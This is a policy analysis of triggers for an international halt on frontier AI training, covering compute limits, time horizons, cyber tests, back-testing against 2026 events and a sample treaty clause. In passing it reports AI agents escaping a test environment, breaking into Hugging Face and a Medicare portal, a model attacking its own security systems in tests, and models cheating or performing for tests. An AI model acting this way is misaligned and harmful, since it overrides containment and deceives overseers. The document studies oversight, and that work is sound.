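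Ordinary safeguards can also lower a model's test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused some scientific questions. It scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it fell to 55.56% and ranked 94th. In another test, the safeguards passed some tasks to an older model, so the results partly reflected that model's abilities. Inspectors would therefore need access to a version without these safeguards, which is also the version thieves would most want to steal.

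### Setting off a halt on purpose

A state or company might also want to trigger a halt. The halt would bind whoever provoked it, but some could still benefit. A country about to lose its lead could preserve it, and one that was behind might expect to catch up in secret. In Li Gan's model, secret catch-up gets faster the longer a pause lasts.

The choice of signal also helps determine who has to stop first. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a compute limit at that level would not have affected them but would have restricted developers that relied on larger runs. A government could therefore choose the threshold that hurts its rival most and defend it on safety grounds. Drafters should calculate which existing models each proposed threshold would cover before they agree on one.

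Once a treaty was in force, a rival could try to create the evidence needed to trigger a halt. Models with public weights would be the easiest targets, because anyone can download one, add tools, train it further and present the result as proof of danger. Scores that depend on public voting are also vulnerable. Rui Min and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred dishonest votes could move a model up the Chatbot Arena rankings.

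Nuclear inspectors have dealt with fabricated evidence. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. About a month later the agency told the Security Council that they were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Inspectors could catch such mistakes by checking names and dates against public records, but a doctored log of an AI model's behaviour might not contain any. An AI agreement should require inspectors to reproduce a result themselves before it counts towards a halt.

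Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but the executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive if three-quarters of the council's members agree within 12 hours. This makes malicious requests riskier without letting the accused country refuse an inspection by itself. However, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the safeguard was untested in that time.

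### Making the signals harder to game

Inspectors could add together all the training runs that contributed to a model, including those for earlier versions and for the larger model that produced its training data. This would deal with most splitting and distillation, but it requires a record of where each model came from, and records become unreliable when developers build on models they downloaded. It could also restrict harmless work. If 100 small companies each trained a translation tool on the output of one huge model, a strict rule would put all 100 above the limit.

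An anti-avoidance clause bans arrangements whose main purpose is to get around the rule. American law already banned emissions software like Volkswagen's, but the company cheated for years before it pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. No court could fine the United States or China in the same way. Proving purpose would also be difficult when a new tokenizer has an innocent explanation but also helps the developer get around the rule. Developers could ask inspectors for a ruling before making such a change, though this would slow honest research.

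Secret tests make it harder to train on the answers, but writing and checking new problems takes a lot of work. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, more than 800 reviews for just over a quarter of one benchmark. The questions may not stay secret either, since a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them. Inspectors could run the tests at a secure site, but then the developer would have to trust them with its weights. Governments also can't check whether a secret test is fair. Inspectors could publish each set of questions after using it, which would help with trust but require a new set every time.

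Using several different kinds of signals makes gaming less likely to succeed. If a developer has a 50% chance of evading each of three signals, and those chances are independent, it has only a 12.5% chance of evading all three. But weak elicitation could lower a benchmark score, a time horizon and a component-task result together, which would leave the chance of evading all three at 50%. More signals also mean more false alarms if any one of them can trigger a halt.

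Signals are more useful as a check on each other when they are of different kinds. Volkswagen's cars appeared to have low emissions until someone compared laboratory results with results from the road. If a developer used ten times as much compute as before and its new model scored lower, inspectors should ask why before they accept the score. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) similarly recommends that oversight rely more on inquiry and less on benchmarks, because models "perform for the test". Conducting an inquiry is slower than applying a fixed threshold, though, and leaves more room for political pressure.

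A yearly review of the thresholds would probably be too slow. Nvidia took about a month to announce a chip that avoided the 2022 limits, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Quarterly reviews would catch evasion sooner but would also give governments four chances a year to weaken the rules. Developers might also rush to start large runs before each new limit took effect. The parties could prevent some of this by applying new limits to runs already under way, but this would waste money that developers had spent in good faith.

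### People inside the laboratories

Evaluators who work inside a company can see training records, internal models and failed experiments that outsiders can't. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

An earlier arrangement was seriously limited because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered, and it could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive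 and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

His reason is fair, since publishing a list of the most effective training methods could make the danger worse. However, any company could give the same reason to hide evidence it found inconvenient. A treaty could let foreign inspectors see the full evidence in secret. But each government would worry that those inspectors were spies, and an inspector who learned how to train a better model couldn't forget it.

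Even a pause is difficult to check from outside. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it says it delayed. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to make that decision.

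Employees may notice gaming that inspectors miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 17% of them, while auditors revealed 10%. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities after speaking up.

An AI agreement could require members to ban such retaliation, let employees report directly to the inspectors and pay rewards for accurate reports. Rewards would attract some false reports, including from rivals, so inspectors would have to confirm each one. Legal protection would be weakest for people who exposed secret government AI projects, who would need it most. In many countries, they could expect treatment similar to that of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who spent 18 years in prison after revealing details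 of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

### Whether direct demonstrations are harder to game

A successful demonstration is hard to dispute. If inspectors watch a model take over a practice network from start to finish, then see it do so again on a network they built themselves, they know it has that ability, even if they don't know how the developer counted its compute or which tokenizer it used. A rival could stage a demonstration with secret human help, but it would have trouble repeating it under the inspectors' control.

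A developer can avoid demonstrating a dangerous capability about as easily as it can arrange a low score. It can skip the test, put little effort into it or hide its strongest model. It can also exploit the treaty's wording, for example by having an employee approve every tenth step of an attack and then arguing that its model had never carried one out "without human guidance". Waiting for demonstrations therefore protects the parties much more from false halts than from concealed dangers.

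Real-world demonstrations are harder to conceal when they have victims. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems by itself, but the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. A company facing a worldwide halt would have had a much stronger reason not to report the breach.

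## When the candidate triggers would have fired from 2023 to 2026

Anyone proposing a trigger can back-test it by estimating which model would have set it off if a treaty had been in force since the start of 2023, and how long before the first serious harm. Developers had no halt to avoid in those years, so the figures are free of the gaming that a treaty would encourage. But anyone choosing a threshold now already knows what happened and could fit the threshold to it.

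### The two reference events

A back-test needs a date on which the danger arrived. For cyber attack, the two candidates are 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and 1 September 2026, when OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

The levels come from the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. In cyber security, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

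- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had strong evidence for the designation. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

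Both dates are open to challenge. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and it depended on weak containment and disabled safeguards as well as on skill. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The Critical designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and its date is when OpenAI reached that judgement, which may be well after the ability appeared. OpenAI had already warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level.

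The designation didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, either. The model came out two days later, on 3 September, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company restricted the most advanced cyber functions.

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate developments. OpenAI later built a test that imitated the conditions of the attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, though this was OpenAI's own test and Astra may have recognised it as one. Still, a more capable model may be less likely to attack anyone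 unprompted, so the first model to have a dangerous ability and the first to cause harm can be different models.

### The crossing dates

The table gives the first model known to have crossed each threshold, dated by its public release or announcement unless marked as an estimate.

| Threshold | Model | Date crossed | Months before the July 2026 attack | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
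| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 40 | No official figure, only outside estimates |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 | February 2025 | 17 | Outside estimates based on xAI's statements |
| 50% horizon of 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 to 8 | By January 2026 |
| 50% horizon of 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 | By March 2026 |
| OpenAI's High cyber level | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5 | On release |
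| Half of the UK's 32-step practice attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 | April 2026 |
| All of the 32-step attack | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | April 2026 |
| 50% horizon of 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | May 2026 |
| Loss below 0.8 on OpenAI's code | An OpenAI model | About June 2026 (estimate) | About 1 | 22 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None (7 weeks after) | 1 September 2026 |

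The dates when the compute triggers would have fired are fairly secure, even though the compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and Grok-3's at 4.6 × 10^26. According to the database *Compute-intensive models*, the Grok-3 estimate draws on the size of xAI's cluster, 100,000 H100 chips, and the company's statement that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25, and 15 times that is 4.5 × 10^26, close to its estimate for Grok-3. Grok-3 would fall below the threshold only if that estimate were more than four times too high.

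GPT-4.5 might also have crossed 10^26. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10^25 from the model's benchmark scores, but this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok-3, so counting it would hardly change the trigger date.

The horizon dates depend on which part of METR's confidence interval a treaty uses. If it used the upper end, GPT-5 would have passed the four-hour trigger and roughly reached the eight-hour one in August 2025. If it used the lower end, Opus 4.6 would have been the first model to fire the four-hour trigger, and Mythos Preview the first to fire the eight-hour one. Mythos Preview's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The choice moves the date of the eight-hour trigger by about eight months. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, described the Opus 4.6 measurement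 as "extremely noisy."

Drafters who chose the practice attack would have to decide whether the trigger should use average or best results. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, but *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post about the size of Mythos Preview's advance, reports that the best of Opus 4.6's ten attempts reached 28. A 24-step threshold based on the best attempt would have fired in February, but the average never reached 24, even for the first version of Mythos Preview that finished the attack.

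OpenAI links losses below 0.8 to new abilities in cyber security and mathematics, but it has not published the date on which its loss fell below that level. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, and OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. The loss therefore fell below 0.8 somewhere between GPT-5.5 and the unreleased model. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, this would have happened around June. A single large improvement could put the real date months away from that, possibly after the attack.

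### What outsiders knew at the time

The loss figures are the clearest example of a reading that an international body would not have had in time to act. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reported that OpenAI published them on 22 November, which was 134 days after the break-in began. A loss trigger that relied on public information would have missed the attack. A treaty that required developers to report losses during training might have given a few weeks of warning.

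METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March but did not add the result to its public chart until 8 May. METR's last relevant measurement before the attack was of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported the result on 26 June, 15 days before the break-in. A trigger at 59 hours, the lower of the two limits calculated earlier for a danger level of 160 hours, would not have fired under METR's usual method of scoring Sol's cheating, but would have fired under either alternative method.

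OpenAI announced that the GPT-5.6 models did "not reach our risk framework's highest level", as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Astra was the first model it placed at that level, called Critical, so none of the models involved in the July attack had that label.

Dating a signal by a model's public release can also make it look later than it was. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. One such unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors with access to internal models could have seen some of these thresholds crossed earlier, though nobody can reconstruct how much earlier.

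The length of the warning also depends on the reference event. The next table measures it from 5 February, when the High designation became public with a launch, and from 8 May, when METR published its 16-hour result.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Warning from the High designation | Warning from the 16-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a test | 26 May | 110 days | 18 days |
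| An OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 133 days | 41 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 156 days | 64 days |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 1 September | 208 days | 116 days |

A slow response takes 128 days. The High designation would have allowed enough time before the Hugging Face attack but not before the agents first escaped onto the internet. METR's 16-hour result would have been too late for all four events. But if inspectors had received that result by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they would have had 147 days before the Critical designation, which is enough.

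### What an early halt would have stopped

A halt triggered at 10^25 FLOP would have left GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, as the strongest model. Developers would not have built reasoning models, agents that can repair large programs, or the model that solved open mathematics problems for OpenAI. If the halt had lasted 40 months, the Hugging Face attack could not have happened when it did.

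A one-year halt would probably just have postponed the attack. Safety researchers could have used the year to improve containment, but no existing agent could break out of a test environment, so they would have had to guess which defences would matter. Stopping in early 2026 would have given them stronger models to study.

Each month of a later halt would also have cost more. Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that rate, a run stopped in February 2026 would have cost about 13 times as much as one stopped in March 2023. A short halt in 2026 could therefore have held up more investment than a long one in 2023, though it would have delayed far fewer improvements.

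The 10^26 trigger would have stopped frontier training before GPT-5 and every other model whose time horizon METR has measured at more than two hours. A cap at the same level would have stopped much less, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it.

The halts in the months before the attack are harder to judge, because some of the agents involved may have already existed. A slow response to the High designation would have finished on 13 June, more than two weeks after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Those agents were also taking part in an evaluation, and a halt that covered only training would have let OpenAI keep testing any model it had already trained, with the same faulty containment.

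A halt could have delayed Astra even if it came too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's precautions therefore delayed some of the work that a treaty would have stopped, but OpenAI also decided when those precautions were sufficient.

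### Models that crossed a threshold without comparable harm

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. None of the 33 was known by then to have carried out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The list includes video generators and models that were well behind the frontier because of weaker methods or data.

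A 10^25 trigger would have fired once, for GPT-4, rather than producing 33 false alarms. Most of the other models would not have existed if the halt had held. The count shows how little we can learn about a particular model from its crossing the threshold. If the models were comparable and each had the same chance of causing such harm, 33 models without an incident would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 9% per model.

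At 10^26 the record is too short to support even that much. Epoch AI lists figures that high for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and labels its Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. It gives no estimate for several others, including o3.

The horizon thresholds also have short track records. At least five public models had reached the four-hour threshold by the time of the attack: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last three had also reached eight hours. METR did not measure every major release, so the true counts are probably higher.

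The lack of a known incident is also weak evidence that a model did no harm. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach at first. It later searched its old runs, but other developers may not have searched theirs. For the 33 models, "no comparable harm" means that nobody had reported any.

Regulators could have raised the compute threshold over time, an option Epoch AI mentions. This would have covered fewer models but made the back-test even harder to interpret. For example, if a treaty had raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, Grok-3 would have triggered it almost immediately.

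### Hindsight and the single history

Some of these thresholds are fairer tests than others because they were set before a model crossed them. The American government chose 10^26 in October 2023, 16 months before Grok-3. OpenAI published its current definitions of High and Critical in April 2025. The 10^26 threshold would have fired 17 months before the Hugging Face attack, High five months before it, and Critical seven weeks after it.

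The European Union chose its 10^25 threshold after GPT-4 had passed it. The four-hour and eight-hour horizons are round numbers that look useful because the outcome is known, and Pachocki singled out a loss of 0.8 after OpenAI had seen what its models could do below it. Almost any quantity that rose steadily from 2023 to 2026 would pass a test like this. With hindsight, someone could find a level of training expenditure or electricity use that AI companies reached 128 days before the attack, but that would be no reason to expect the same level to give 128 days of warning next time.

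The late Critical designation is the most useful result, since nobody adjusted it to fit the attack. It suggests that serious harm can begin below the level a company reserves for its most dangerous models. The agents at Hugging Face had leaked credentials, so they could do damage without defeating many hardened systems. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the attack happened during an internal test. Someone who thinks the attack was too minor to justify a halt could reply that the designation came at about the right time.

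A treaty would also have changed the readings, because OpenAI would have had far more reason to avoid the High label if it had triggered a halt. In February 2026 the label required only safeguards. The loss threshold can be checked only against OpenAI's models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other laboratory's figures were available when OpenAI published its own. Anthropic released figures 12 days later, but they use a different scale.

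All of these dates concern cyber attacks, and we can compare them with two events in 2026. There is no such event for an AI-assisted pandemic or for fully automated AI research. A trigger that would have fired five months before the Hugging Face attack could still fire years too early for one of those dangers, or after it had arrived.

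## What a signal should be allowed to set off

A trigger that fires years too early does far less harm if it sends inspectors to one company than if it stops frontier training in every country. Drafters therefore have to decide what each signal may set off as well as where to put its threshold. They have four designs to choose from:

| Design | Who measures | Who decides | How the halt ends | Who supports it |
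|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal halts training automatically | Developers, with inspectors checking | The drafters, in advance | By a rule in the treaty or a new vote | Few people |
| Several signals together halt training | Developers and outside testers | The drafters, in advance | When safeguards reach an agreed standard | OpenAI comes close |
| A signal opens an inspection, and only a further finding halts training | Inspectors with access to the model | Safety institutes or a regulator | Often left open | Scholefield and colleagues; Anthropic, for American law |
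| A cap or ban applies from the start | Inspectors who count chips and computation | The parties, when they sign | When the parties agree that training is safe | MIRI |

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that separate thresholds could be used to increase scrutiny, require safeguards, pause development or decide on release. They were divided about the role of training compute, but widely agreed that no risk should be judged unacceptable on compute alone. Most wanted companies to report publicly when they cross a threshold, but they didn't agree on what else companies should do. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good tool, so it may overstate support for them.

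Schuett and colleagues also distinguish red lines from capability thresholds, which a treaty could easily confuse. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a capability threshold is one that a developer may cross if its safeguards are good enough. For example, a red line at the ability to take over a well-defended network would forbid building any model that can do it, whereas a capability threshold would let a developer keep such a model in a sufficiently secure laboratory.

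### Halting automatically

An automatic halt would save the 30 days that states might otherwise spend deciding, because the parties would have already made the political decision. But the halt would be only as reliable as the signal that triggers it, and none of the signals is reliable enough to justify an automatic halt by itself.

Governments could build the halt into hardware. Chips that can train frontier models would run large jobs only with a valid permit, and the permits would expire when the signal crossed its threshold, so no government could quietly ignore the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues review a related idea, chip software that detects unauthorised clusters, but caution that such methods need more research and might require owners to replace or refit existing chips. Whoever issued the permits could also switch off a rival's data centres, so the United States and China would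 both have a strong reason to refuse the scheme.

Requiring several signals to agree reduces false alarms if the signals fail for different reasons. OpenAI's loss-based limits come close to this design because they would also rely on other measurements. But signals such as loss and time horizons measure general skill, so agreement between them is a better reason to freeze one model for a few weeks than to stop everyone's training for a year.

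### Inspecting before halting

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which the AI safety institutes that oversee the audits would also set and revise the compute threshold. The institutes would test models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and member states would have to enforce any pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

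The weak point is who does the testing. Some of these tests need security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, under pressure from governments that want to stay ahead. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections, which would help. Their list of provisions also has no rule for ending a pause. Another proposal they review would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, but someone would still have to define "adequate".

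Inspectors also need to know in advance what finding would justify a halt. Luca Righetti advises starting with a result that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial showing that non-experts could make a biological weapon, and working backwards to a test that people can run.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for the United States, in stages. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes an earlier framework, which would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish risk reports every six months and have an independent evaluator, but they would not have to halt training.

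Dario Amodei goes further in his latest essay, where he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, through a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values for them.

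Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Counting chips is easier than judging safeguards, but a cap limits harmless research as well as dangerous research.

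### Slowing down without a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He thinks they can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

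His November essay adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building better AI systems faster than people can follow. A 90-day wait is shorter than the 128 days a slow international response might take, but it would delay the most worrying use of a new model while inspectors tested it.

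Lifland's modelling suggests that what a company has to stop matters more than how long it stops:

| Measure | Estimated delay to the full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days (delay to dangerous capabilities generally) |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months |

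These are median estimates from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The comparison also favours the waits because they apply repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens only once. But the difference has a plausible explanation, since a company that postpones a training run can keep doing research and catch up. A treaty that only stopped large training runs might therefore gain very little time.

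Anthropic chose the six-week delay itself and says it will extend the delay if it needs more time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders have one piece of evidence that the delay happened. techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

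### Setting a cap in advance

A standing cap doesn't depend on a warning signal, so nobody has to agree that danger is near before it applies. MIRI's proposed cap on training compute is the most detailed example. Inspectors would still have to check compliance, but they would never have to interpret a test score during a crisis.

The difficulty comes earlier, when states have to accept the burden without the pressure of a recent alarm. They would also have to agree on a compute threshold. The proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues begin to regulate or restrict training at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Trade restrictions are one way to attract members. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed that states certified as following the rules would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

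Some politicians would ban a kind of AI instead of an amount of computation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Without a measurable definition of superintelligence, whoever enforces such a ban would still need a signal to decide which training runs might produce it.

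### Whether a halt is possible and whom it would help

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

A halt that included China would largely remove the worry about authoritarian states. thezvi reads Amodei as objecting to a pause by the United States alone, and wants him to say whether he would support one that covered everyone. Amodei's other two reasons would apply even then. The benefits of AI are real and should count against a halt. The inspections are supposed to test whether companies can build AI safely, so negotiators shouldn't assume the answer in a treaty.

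Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone wouldn't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan could work if Beijing saw the pause as a sign of good faith, but Beijing might also see a chance to catch up.

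Others doubt that companies would ever slow down. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said a pause was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk would never agree, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Three months later, Musk publicly supported Amodei's first essay. But that support required no sacrifice from him, and no company has yet shown that it would obey a halt it disagreed with.

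Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when only large laboratories can afford to follow the rules, those laboratories get to write them and keep competitors out. Amodei's rules would partly address this by exempting smaller companies. But a halt would still preserve the current ranking, since the leaders could keep selling the best existing models while nobody trained a better one. Inspections don't have that effect, which is another reason to require more evidence for a halt than for inspections.

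Le Pogam also asks who would oversee the officials with the power to halt all training. Published evidence, a right to dispute it and a fixed end date would each limit these officials. None of these would help much against a government that controlled its own inspectors.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that matter most, has accepted a halt. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development and exclude it from global AI governance. The newspaper had some reason to say this, because Amodei combines cooperation on safety with strict controls on chip exports.

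Existing agreements are much weaker than any of the four designs. The White House Accord encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a first warning under a treaty, but inspections would need a separate agreement. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei described an international speed limit on self-improving AI as only just possible and compared it to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Even coordination among American companies would need an exemption from antitrust law.

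American policy may change when Democrats, who have promised to make AI regulation a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. A domestic inspection law therefore looks more likely than a treaty, and it could give the United States inspectors and test methods that a later treaty would need.

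### A sample clause

This clause for cyber attacks combines an inspection with an automatic halt. All its numbers are invented.

1. **Signals.** An inspection opens when a model has used more than 10^25 FLOP, including the training of any model that supplied its data, and also averages at least 24 of 32 steps on a supervised practice attack.
2. **Freeze.** The developer stops training the model, stops using it for research and locks away its weights.
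3. **Finding.** Within 21 days, inspectors give the model 20 attempts at taking over defended networks it has never seen. Two successes count as a finding of danger.
4. **Dispute.** Any party has three days to dispute the result, whichever way it went. A panel from other countries then makes 40 new attempts within 18 days. Three successes are a finding of danger, and the panel's result is final.
5. **Halt.** A final finding of danger halts frontier training in every member state without another vote.
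6. **End.** The halt ends when safeguards have stopped the attack in 29 tests in a row, or after a year unless two-thirds of the parties renew it.

Suppose a company in country A trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using data from an older model that took 3 × 10^25. The new model averages 26 steps, so both signals have crossed their thresholds and the freeze begins. The inspectors then record four takeovers in 20 attempts. Country A disputes the result because the inspectors had left a password in a file where no competent company would keep one. The panel removes the password and starts again.

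If the model succeeds in five of the panel's 40 attempts, the halt starts on day 42, but if it succeeds only once, the freeze lifts without a halt. With one success in 40, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence), so inspectors should test the model again whenever the developer improves it or gives it better tools.

The panel makes more attempts because 20 are too few to settle a dispute. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would be found dangerous in 61% of the inspectors' tests and 78% of the panel's. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the figures are about 2% and less than 1%.

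Letting any party dispute a reassuring result protects against inspectors who favour the developer, but it also lets a rival extend the freeze from three weeks to six. Amodei called a delay of that length very substantial. The parties could limit each country to one challenge a year.

Country A might also refuse to admit the inspectors. If a refusal halted training everywhere, any country that wanted a global halt could cause one by turning inspectors away. A better default would be to suspend frontier training only in country A until it admitted the inspectors, and to restrict trade with it if it kept training.

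The whole process would take 51 days, including the nine days OpenAI took to stop and secure its models. For a signal that doubles every four months, the threshold could then be as high as 75% of the danger level, compared with 48% for the 128-day response. But only one model is frozen during the first 42 days, so a competitor a month behind could reach the same level before the halt began.

The rule for ending the halt may be the hardest part to agree on. Twenty-nine successful tests in a row give 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 90% of attacks. Reaching the same confidence that the safeguards stop at least 99% would take 299 in a row, and a single failure would restart the count.
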